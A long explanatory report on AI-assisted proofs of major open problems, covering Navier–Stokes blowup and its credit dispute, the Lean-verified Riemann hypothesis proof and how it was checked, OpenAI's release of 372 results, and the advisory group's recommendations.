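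Readers have had some trouble with both proofs. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its solution, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were not learning much from it. Researchers have since begun to rework the solution in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), its second part, and *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). Tao called the unforced paper "technically human-readable" but said that it still needed proper, professional writing.

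### The programme behind the proofs

The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been constructing blowups with outside forces for several years. In Tao's general description of their strategy, they start with a smooth flow and the force that drives it, then add a finer ripple. If the ripple is fairly strong but requires only a tiny change in the force, they can repeat the step with finer and finer ripples. In the limit the flow blows up, while the force stays under control.

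Tao notes in a separate post that the ripples can be strong because the larger flow amplifies them exponentially. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done this for several equations, but mostly with forces that were not perfectly smooth. On 7 September, Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had used AI heavily, released proofs with smooth forces for three simpler fluid equations, including Euler. Scientific American reports that they had the Euler result by 15 August and had checked it in Lean, but were still trying to turn a barely readable AI explanation into a proper paper.

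In a statement quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buckmaster credited the two Spaniards with the basic ideas and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The historical section of OpenAI's paper did not mention either of them in the 8 September version, and theHigherGeometer complained about this the next day. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), from 10 September, cites their work as references 6 to 8 in OpenAI's paper, so the company seems to have added these references quickly. The society considered OpenAI's strategy closely related to that of the two Spaniards.

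### The dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI

Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction that it learned about from his work with Alpöge, though he said he was not accusing anyone. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that he also asked whether private material from their sessions with Codex had played a part. He alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck had wanted Alpöge's name removed from a joint publication because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Buckmaster said that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

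OpenAI agrees that the rumor prompted its effort and that it later connected the rumor with the pair, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. It says it contacted them after finishing its proof, believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and offered a simultaneous release that would recognize their priority. It then learned that they had solved the forced Euler problem, which it acknowledges they did first.

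At first OpenAI said it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, in a statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, it said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months, which include the breakthrough of 15 August, to have influenced the system. Outsiders can't check either statement without access to OpenAI's records.

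Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI used a smooth force, an approach hardly anyone else was pursuing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the official problem description lists that approach and OpenAI says it gave its agents all four statements in the description. The agents could also search a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

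The two sides also disagree about how similar the methods are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the approaches appeared to be different, while Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Both are partly right. In each case, a larger flow amplifies small ripples while the force stays smooth. But in the approach that Tao describes, the ripples barely affect the larger flow and eventually take over from it. In OpenAI's proof, the ripples are designed to affect the larger flow by cancelling the part that would need an infinite force.

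None of this proves whether OpenAI used private work. The rumor alone probably helped, because it gave the company a reason to spend millions of dollars on the problem just as other people were getting close to solving it.

### Who might receive the prize

The institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". It hoped for "waves of new human understanding" as mathematicians studied the work, and said its process for judging solutions and assigning credit was "deliberately unhurried". It did not say whether it regarded a blowup with a force as a satisfactory answer, although its rules allow it to consider a solution in either direction.

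OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize and presents the result as evidence of how fast its models are improving. But the institute accepts no claims, so this doesn't settle who might receive the money. The rules mention people and their heirs but not software. Europa Press's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) drew attention to the clause on earlier insights, under which Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could receive a share, as Perelman thought Hamilton should have. Alpöge and Buckmaster could also be candidates for their proof without a force.

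The two-year wait begins only when a qualifying outlet publishes a solution. OpenAI released its manuscript on its own website, and Alpöge and Buckmaster put theirs on the code-sharing site GitHub. Even if a journal accepted one of them by the end of 2026, the institute could not award the prize until the end of 2028.

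## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that people do not yet understand

Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, on 20 November 2026, the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster released their Navier–Stokes proof. Within a day, the communities behind Lean and its library certified that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct. But nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

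### What the hypothesis states

The Riemann zeta function starts out as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s greater than 1, the sum is finite. Leonhard Euler found that it equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p, so the function contains information about the primes. Each factor expands to 1 + 1/pˢ + 1/p²ˢ + …, and multiplying these series together produces every term of the sum exactly once, because every whole number factors into primes in only one way.

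In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended ζ to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that their real part is always ½. Riemann wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted in Evans, 2025, *The Riemann Hypothesis and other unsolved problems*).

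The position of the zeros limits how irregular the primes can be. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, overestimates that count by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to x is less than √x · ln(x)/(8π) once x is above 2,657. At one trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. If even one zero had a real part of 0.8, the error would at times grow almost as fast as x^0.8.

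The hypothesis was on Hilbert's list in 1900, as Gresham College's *Prime-time mathematics* recounts, and on the Clay institute's a century later. Thousands of published results assume it. Few mathematicians doubted it, and computers had confirmed the first 12 trillion cases, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026). But calculation can mislead in this subject. The logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes in every case computed so far, yet mathematicians have known since 1914 that it must eventually give an underestimate, probably for the first time near 10³¹⁶.

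Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. In August, Claude improved a partial result about the zeros, but Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. In October, five weeks before the proof, Tao said that the problem was out of AI's reach and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, as Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*.

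### A proof released as code

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), he says in the note that the work ran from 6 October to 16 November, and he credits the decisive idea to Claude. He also admits there that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

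The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. There was no accompanying paper, and Alpöge explained that a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he called that figure a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he had let the Lean version grow because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and guessed that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

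The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejected the cynical interpretation of the timing. The timing has no bearing on whether the proof is correct, because anyone with a large enough computer could download the files and check them.

### What the checks established

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them in turn.

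1. Does the formal statement match the ordinary one? Alpöge used a definition that was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that it was the same as Alpöge's theorem.
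4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker? Lean's own kernel accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

These checks used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. Sutherland (2026) gives the details in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The copy takes up about 62 gigabytes, and one independent checker checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Two older checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions, but no checker rejected it.

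In a library of this size, some definitions may not mean what their names suggest. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an independent audit of the archive, examines the case of an intermediate definition that everything satisfies. A lemma that uses such a definition may be worthless as an explanation, but the final theorem still follows. Only the definitions that the final statement depends on have to mean what mathematicians think they mean.

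The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm its correctness "with full certainty". The Association was right that nobody understood the proof. But no long proof can be confirmed with full certainty, and this one leaves much less doubt than an ordinary refereed paper. For comparison, Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil posted another attempted proof on the same day, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written by a human for humans. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

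### Reading the formal statement

People still had to judge whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, it is a single line that mathematicians wrote before any proof existed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added it to Mathlib. Under this statement, a complex number s has real part ½ if the zeta function is zero at s, s is not a negative even integer, and s is not 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests what each of the two exclusions does by removing it.

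| Condition in Lean | Meaning | If we remove it |
|---|---|---|
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of ζ | The statement is false, because it would cover nearly every complex number |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not −2, −4, −6, … | The statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 |
| `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 | Nothing changes |

The last condition, s ≠ 1, is there because ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. David Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude s = 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the arbitrary value at 1 were 0, the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler added the condition, but it turned out to be unnecessary because the value is not 0. Mathlib's construction involves 1/(1 − s), and because Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0, ζ(1) comes out at about −0.977.

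Another check avoids complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality: for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.781. The inequality fails at 5,040, whose divisors add up to 19,344, slightly more than the formula's value of about 19,237. It holds at 10,080, whose divisors add up to 39,312, less than the formula's value of about 39,877. Maier reports that the new proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields Robin's inequality in Lean. The proof and the formalization would have been unlikely to fit together if Mathlib's definition of ζ had been wrong in some way that mattered.

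The archive also contains proofs of the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. These statements came with the release, so they lacked the years of scrutiny that statements in Mathlib receive. But the statements of all five theorems take up only about twenty lines.

### From 17 million lines to 700 pages

Volunteers first tried to shorten the archive automatically. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that deleting unused code would have saved at most 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. But the volunteers learned that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the archive. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that Lean's library lacked.

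On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has two editions, one of about 300,000 lines with explanations for human readers and one of about 76,000 lines. An ordinary computer can build the shorter edition in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful machine. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all six kernels tested accepted the shorter edition. Their acceptance is further evidence that the theorem is correct, and the shorter proof confirms that most of the original's length had little to do with the difficulty of the problem.

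Rubinstein had meanwhile used several AI systems to write a guide in the language of classical number theory. By 22 November it had 265 pages, but it still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove. A complete written proof followed at the end of the month in Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The paper, about 700 pages long, follows Sernau's version but relies on published mathematics instead of the Lean files. Liu used AI systems for drafting, reasoning and checking, and thanks a reader for pointing out an error.

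According to Maier, Alpöge traces the main idea of the proof to a method that Sergei Stepanov used for the related problem of counting the points on a curve. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeated zeros separately. If it vanishes m times over at each of N points, then mN is at most d, so N is at most d/m. The more often it vanishes at each point, the better the bound on N. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over, and Claude's idea was to imitate this with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function attached to one group of symmetries into a function attached to another group.

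In Liu's version, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Let R be the amount by which a certain weighted sum over prime powers up to x exceeds its expected value. A zero with real part above ½ would make R too large again and again as x grows. It is therefore enough to show that R is never much larger than 1/√x.
2. Use a chain of m theta lifts to construct a lattice, a grid of points in a space of very many dimensions, and estimate the size V of its cells in two ways.
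3. The upper estimate contains R multiplied by the length of the chain, but the lower estimate doesn't contain R. On a logarithmic scale and leaving out many details, we get A − E ≤ V ≤ A − mR + E, where A is the same quantity on both sides and E covers the errors.
4. It follows that mR is at most 2E. The chain has at least √x links, and E is smaller than a tiny power of x. Dividing by m gives the required bound on R.

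The ½ in the Riemann hypothesis thus comes from the length of the chain. Proving the lower estimate is much harder than this outline suggests and takes up nearly half of Liu's paper.

Mathematicians have also begun to use the idea elsewhere. On 29 November Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released preprints that extend the result to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems. Both preprints use the same basic strategy but reach the result in quite different ways. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

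This is fast progress for two weeks. On 24 November Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A few days later specialists had a 700-page text, written with AI, that they could read. This is only a start. For people to understand the proof, many of them will have to work through the text and find out which parts are essential.

### The four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture

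Mathematicians had argued twice before over famous proofs that nobody could check by hand. According to the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that every map contains at least one of about 1,900 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours confirming that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map that needs five colors, so no such map exists.

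Many mathematicians disliked the proof because they couldn't verify the computer's part. The errors that readers found over the next few years were in the part that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken corrected them. Confidence grew in 1997, when another team published a simpler proof that used 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, 29 years after the original.

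The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After four years, they reported that they were 99% certain but couldn't check all the calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005. Hales wanted more certainty than that and had already started a project to produce a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014.

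In both cases, people understood the plan of the proof from the beginning, including why a finite list of cases was enough. The part that nobody could read was a large amount of routine calculation. The formal proof came last and removed the remaining doubt. With the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first, and the part that nobody had read contained the ideas. Pagel calls the task of finding them the extraction problem. Nobody expects to find a new theory in Appel and Haken's list of arrangements, but the Riemann archive very likely contains unknown connections between parts of mathematics.

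The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, is a closer precedent. Mathematicians accepted it although its proof covers tens of thousands of pages and no one person had fully understood it, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes. But people wrote the papers that make up the proof, and presumably each part had at least one author who understood it. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the proof in November 2026, it reported 96 minor errors in 47 papers.

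### Whether a checked proof is enough for the prize

In its statement of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and referred to a proof "found and formally verified". It raised no doubts about whether the proof is correct. The statement was warmer than the one on Navier–Stokes in September, in which the institute wrote only that the problem had apparently been settled.

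It then wrote that the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. Although the institute calls this understanding "required", the conditions for the prize call for general acceptance and don't mention understanding. The institute connects the two by saying that its rules concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". On that interpretation, acceptance based only on a proof checker would not be enough.

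When the institute wrote its rules, it had little reason to separate the two kinds of acceptance, because mathematicians accepted a long proof by understanding it. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote that almost no theorem would ever have a full formal deduction, in a passage quoted in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein 2025). The institute says that formal verification was far less developed when it devised the rules. That is true, but its board approved the current version in 2018, four years after the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The institute has not announced any change. Its president, Martin Bridson, discussed the future of the prizes in a Numberphile podcast interview published two days before the statement.

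There is a good case for paying as soon as a proof has passed such thorough checks. The prize is for a proof, and waiting will not make this one more correct. Experts scrutinized Perelman's proof for years before mathematicians could be confident in it, while checking this one in Lean gave them that confidence in a day. A requirement that people understand the proof is also vague. If it means that one person must understand every step, the classification of finite simple groups might still fail it. If a few specialists are enough, the institute would have to decide how many after the problem had already been solved.

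Credit is the strongest reason to wait. The institute has to take earlier insights into account, but Lean does not require a proof to cite anyone, and a list of logical dependencies doesn't show which idea was decisive. The argument draws on much of the number theory of the past fifty years, according to Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites from Quanta Magazine. A committee would have to understand how the proof works to decide whether any of the people behind that work deserve a share. The dispute over Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's contribution to Navier–Stokes shows how easily a fast decision could be wrong.

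Paying immediately would also reward people for releasing code and leaving the explanation to others. This argument is weaker, because a million dollars means little to an AI company and Alpöge already has the fame. He also plans a proper paper and talks. But future solvers might have less reason to explain their proofs if the institute paid for the code alone.

On balance the institute is right to wait, as long as it doesn't treat the delay as doubt about the theorem. It could say now that the hypothesis is proved and decide about the money later, when experts can trace where the ideas came from. The prize shouldn't automatically go to whoever publishes the first readable version, since the institute chose Perelman over the people who wrote out his proof in detail.

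## OpenAI's release of 372 results: more solutions than anyone could read

Volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because so many people wanted to know whether it was correct, but few problems attract that much attention. Six weeks earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI had released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and specialists had to decide which to read first.

### Ten results in August

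About two months earlier, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results by an internal version of Astra. Each solves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. For example, Eugène Ehrhart asked how large a convex shape (one without dents or holes) can be if its center of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. In the plane, the maximum area is 4.5, which is the area of the triangle with corners at (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Astra determined the maximum in every dimension.

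Ehrhart's question also shows how statement match could fail. If the Lean statement accidentally required the shape to be symmetric about its center, Lean would accept a proof of a nineteenth-century theorem by Hermann Minkowski, in which the maximum area in the plane is 4. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls such a result a theorem that is true and off target. OpenAI made such mistakes fairly easy to look for by releasing Lean proofs of all ten results, with a list of the twelve formal statements that a reader has to compare with the original questions.

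Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems Astra had failed to solve, and asked for the prompts. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said that the company had tried other major problems without success but hadn't spent much on each.

The cost of each solution can't be calculated without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried. OpenAI estimated the token cost at roughly $2,000, which Willison takes to be the limit for each problem. If every attempt cost that much and OpenAI tried 20 problems, it solved half of them and paid $4,000 per solution. If it tried 1,000, it solved 1% and paid $200,000 per solution.

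Levent Alpöge soon gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within 24 hours. This suggests that OpenAI owed part of its success to trying many problems, and that Astra was not the only model that could solve these ones. It doesn't mean that Fable could solve half of all major open problems, since OpenAI had already picked out ten that an AI could solve.

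One of the ten improved on a theorem that Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, proved in 2016. It concerns games in which two players who can't communicate, but may share entangled quantum particles, each answer a referee's question. Yuen proved that if the players can't be certain of winning one round, their chance of winning every round when they play many at once falls at least polynomially with the number of rounds. Astra started from his paper and proved that it falls exponentially. Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he would still not know why anyone would have tried this approach. OpenAI had published an account of the model's reasoning, but he found a leap of intuition at the important step.

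### The October release in numbers

On 28 August, OpenAI began training another internal model, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem. By 21 September it had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The 372 problems in the October release came from about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. The approximate counts below are calculated from percentages reported by Leech and colleagues.

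| What we count | Problems | Share of those posed |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution, by OpenAI's count | 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof | 156 | 4% |

For about 100 of the other problems, the model solved only special cases. A result can also make real progress on a problem without solving it. For example, mathematicians want to know the fewest colors needed to color every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Seven colors are enough, and mathematicians have known since 2018 that four are not. A paper listed in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) shows that five are not enough either, so the answer is six or seven.

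Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is unlikely to have become five times worse, so the difference probably comes from which problems OpenAI counted. The October figure is more informative than anything the company released in August, but mathematicians can't tell from a total of 4,000 which problems the model failed to solve.

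Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had reason to want such a list. He and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that quantum computers can't greatly outperform ordinary ones on a certain kind of yes-or-no question. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he was surprised the conjecture was missing from the release, and that he assumed OpenAI had tried it. A startup, Physical Superintelligence, announced a proof a month later. If OpenAI had tried and failed, experts could have learned something about how hard the problem was.

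Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the others needed a general argument, so the model did not succeed mainly through the kind of search Gowers had imagined after the unit distance result.

The solutions were also cheap. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost the same, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each fully solved problem.

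### Errors and dependence between papers

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one of them contained a sign error, which also ruined a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 more. These 17 make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure counts only problems found in the first four days. OpenAI warned in the repository that some results without formal proofs "could have issues".

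The sign error shows why it is risky to publish many connected results at once. Another paper in the release, 62 pages long, is about whether any algorithm can determine which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers, but the question for fractions had stayed open. The proof depends on two other papers in the release, and outsiders had not confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the final theorem would have about an 86% chance of being fully proved.

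Formal proofs are a good defense against errors of this kind, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Some matches are easier to check than others. A 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's library, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

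Before October, mathematicians could not rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width. Tim Santens had thought of a theorem that did so as "complete science fiction", and he was astonished to see one. After 45 days, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, a much stronger result, made the theorem obsolete. Anyone who had spent those weeks working through its 199 pages had been studying a result that was about to be replaced, though the theorem's methods may still prove useful.

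### The Unique Games theorem

One of the most important results in the release is a proof of the Unique Games conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns equations of the form x − y = b, in which we keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number p. Take p = 5 and the equations

x₁ − x₂ = 1,  x₂ − x₃ = 2,  x₁ − x₃ = 4

Adding the first two equations gives x₁ − x₃ = 3, so the three can't all hold, though any two can. When all the equations in a set can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because we can choose a value for one unknown and work out the others from it.

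Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard when the equations can't all be satisfied at once. Even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of them, finding one that satisfies just 1% would be NP-hard for large enough p. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this task would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems and settle P versus NP.

If Khot's conjecture is true and P does not equal NP, there are limits on how close fast algorithms can be guaranteed to get to the best solution for many optimization problems. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and under these assumptions no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage.

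OpenAI released the proof with a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working on the conjecture since about 2009. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, includes the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. It relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results didn't apply, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She called the central construction "some alien craziness", and when she asked GPT-6 Astra what it was supposed to achieve, the model assembled an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

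In a proof of this kind, the mathematician translates a problem already known to be hard into a set of equations. The construction is a code that represents each piece of a possible solution in a highly redundant form, so that comparing two entries can reveal a false encoding. Each entry becomes an unknown, and each comparison becomes an equation. A real solution must satisfy nearly all of the equations (completeness). If no real solution exists, it must be impossible to satisfy more than a few of them (soundness).

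Earlier attempts used two standard codes. The Hadamard code takes every possible selection of digits from a message of zeros and ones and records whether each selection's sum is odd or even. The long code records the value of every possible yes-or-no function of the message. The Hadamard code is much shorter, with 32 entries for a five-digit message compared with about 4.3 billion for the long code.

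A noise test checks an encoding by comparing an entry with one at a slightly altered position. In the long code, if we change 1% of a function's values at random, the entry for our message changes only 1% of the time. In the Hadamard code, if the message contains 100 ones and we add or drop each digit from the selection with a probability of 1%, the entry changes about 43% of the time, so even a correct encoding would fail the test too often. Moshkovitz describes the new code as "Hadamard with a noise test", built by a recursive, tree-like construction.

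She spent the next few weeks studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and GPT-6 Astra. On 4 November she gave a public lecture on it in Austin, which nearly 200 people attended in person or online. In three hours she covered where the earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code avoids their limitations, but did not get to the soundness analysis. Other experts were still writing fuller versions of the proof.

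This was a fast start for such a strange proof, but it took a group that included the person who posed the conjecture and someone who had worked on it for about 17 years. Most of the 372 problems will not get such expert readers working on them full time. On the first night, Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code, so there may be more work to do after reading this one.

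The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was in better shape when it reached readers. Physical Superintelligence told Aaronson about it several weeks before the announcement and asked him to keep it secret. By the time he wrote about it in November, human experts had gone through the proof, and four researchers had written an exposition that he considered beautiful. But secrecy causes problems for people who aren't told. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes how rumors of the Unique Games proof led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own.

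### Why reading became the slow step

In June, First Proof's referees needed about one and a half working days per proof. At that rate, one specialist would take about 1,080 working days, or five years, to read all 722 papers. That is probably an underestimate, because many of these papers are much longer than First Proof's, and no specialist could referee more than a small part of the release. The model spent about 1,100 hours thinking to produce all 372 results, and many copies can work at the same time.

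The work can't be shared equally among the world's mathematicians either. Henry Wilton, who works on infinite groups and the geometry behind them, cares about more than a dozen of the problems in the release. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed comments, he estimates that checking and digesting those proofs will take months, and says that the papers vary wildly in quality.

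Lean saves some of this time, but more than half of the problems lacked complete formal proofs, and formal proofs are hard to learn from. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Lean versions are long and often pedantic. It also quotes a question the mathematician David Bessis asked in August: if announcing a solution can make someone famous in an afternoon, who then has an incentive to "sort out the mess"? Someone who spends three months confirming an AI proof has no new theorem to publish, and a better proof may have appeared in the meantime.

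Someone has to decide which papers are worth reading. An AI-compiled list of the 500 most important problems in mathematics already included 90 of the problems in the release, but importance is hard to judge from outside a field. For example, one result is a faster method for multiplying very large whole numbers. The previous record took about n log n steps for numbers with n digits. The new method lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999, a difference too small to notice on a real computer. Aaronson still lists it among the highlights because it broke a barrier dating from the 1960s.

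Specialists can recognize more. Xiaolei Wu recognized almost all the major open problems in group theory in the section on that subject. Roman Sauer found that the model had solved two seemingly unrelated problems with one of his favorite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from the theory of dynamical systems. An automatic ranking by the fame of the problems would have missed that connection, which may matter more to geometers than either answer.

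### The advisory group's recommendations

Before publishing, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they created an independent group, AGMAI, instead. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. The members are unpaid. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the duty of confidentiality.

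The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI then published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September. The paper opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest is advice for companies that continue this testing anyway.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
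|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Called it important to continue |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | Included complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems |
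| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems attempted |
| Pay for work on human understanding, but let others decide how to spend the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

AGMAI also wanted companies to search the literature for related ideas and have a model rewrite each proof as a readable paper. Moshkovitz's experience suggests that OpenAI had not done enough of this for one of its most important results. The company committed to improving citations and exposition in future releases.

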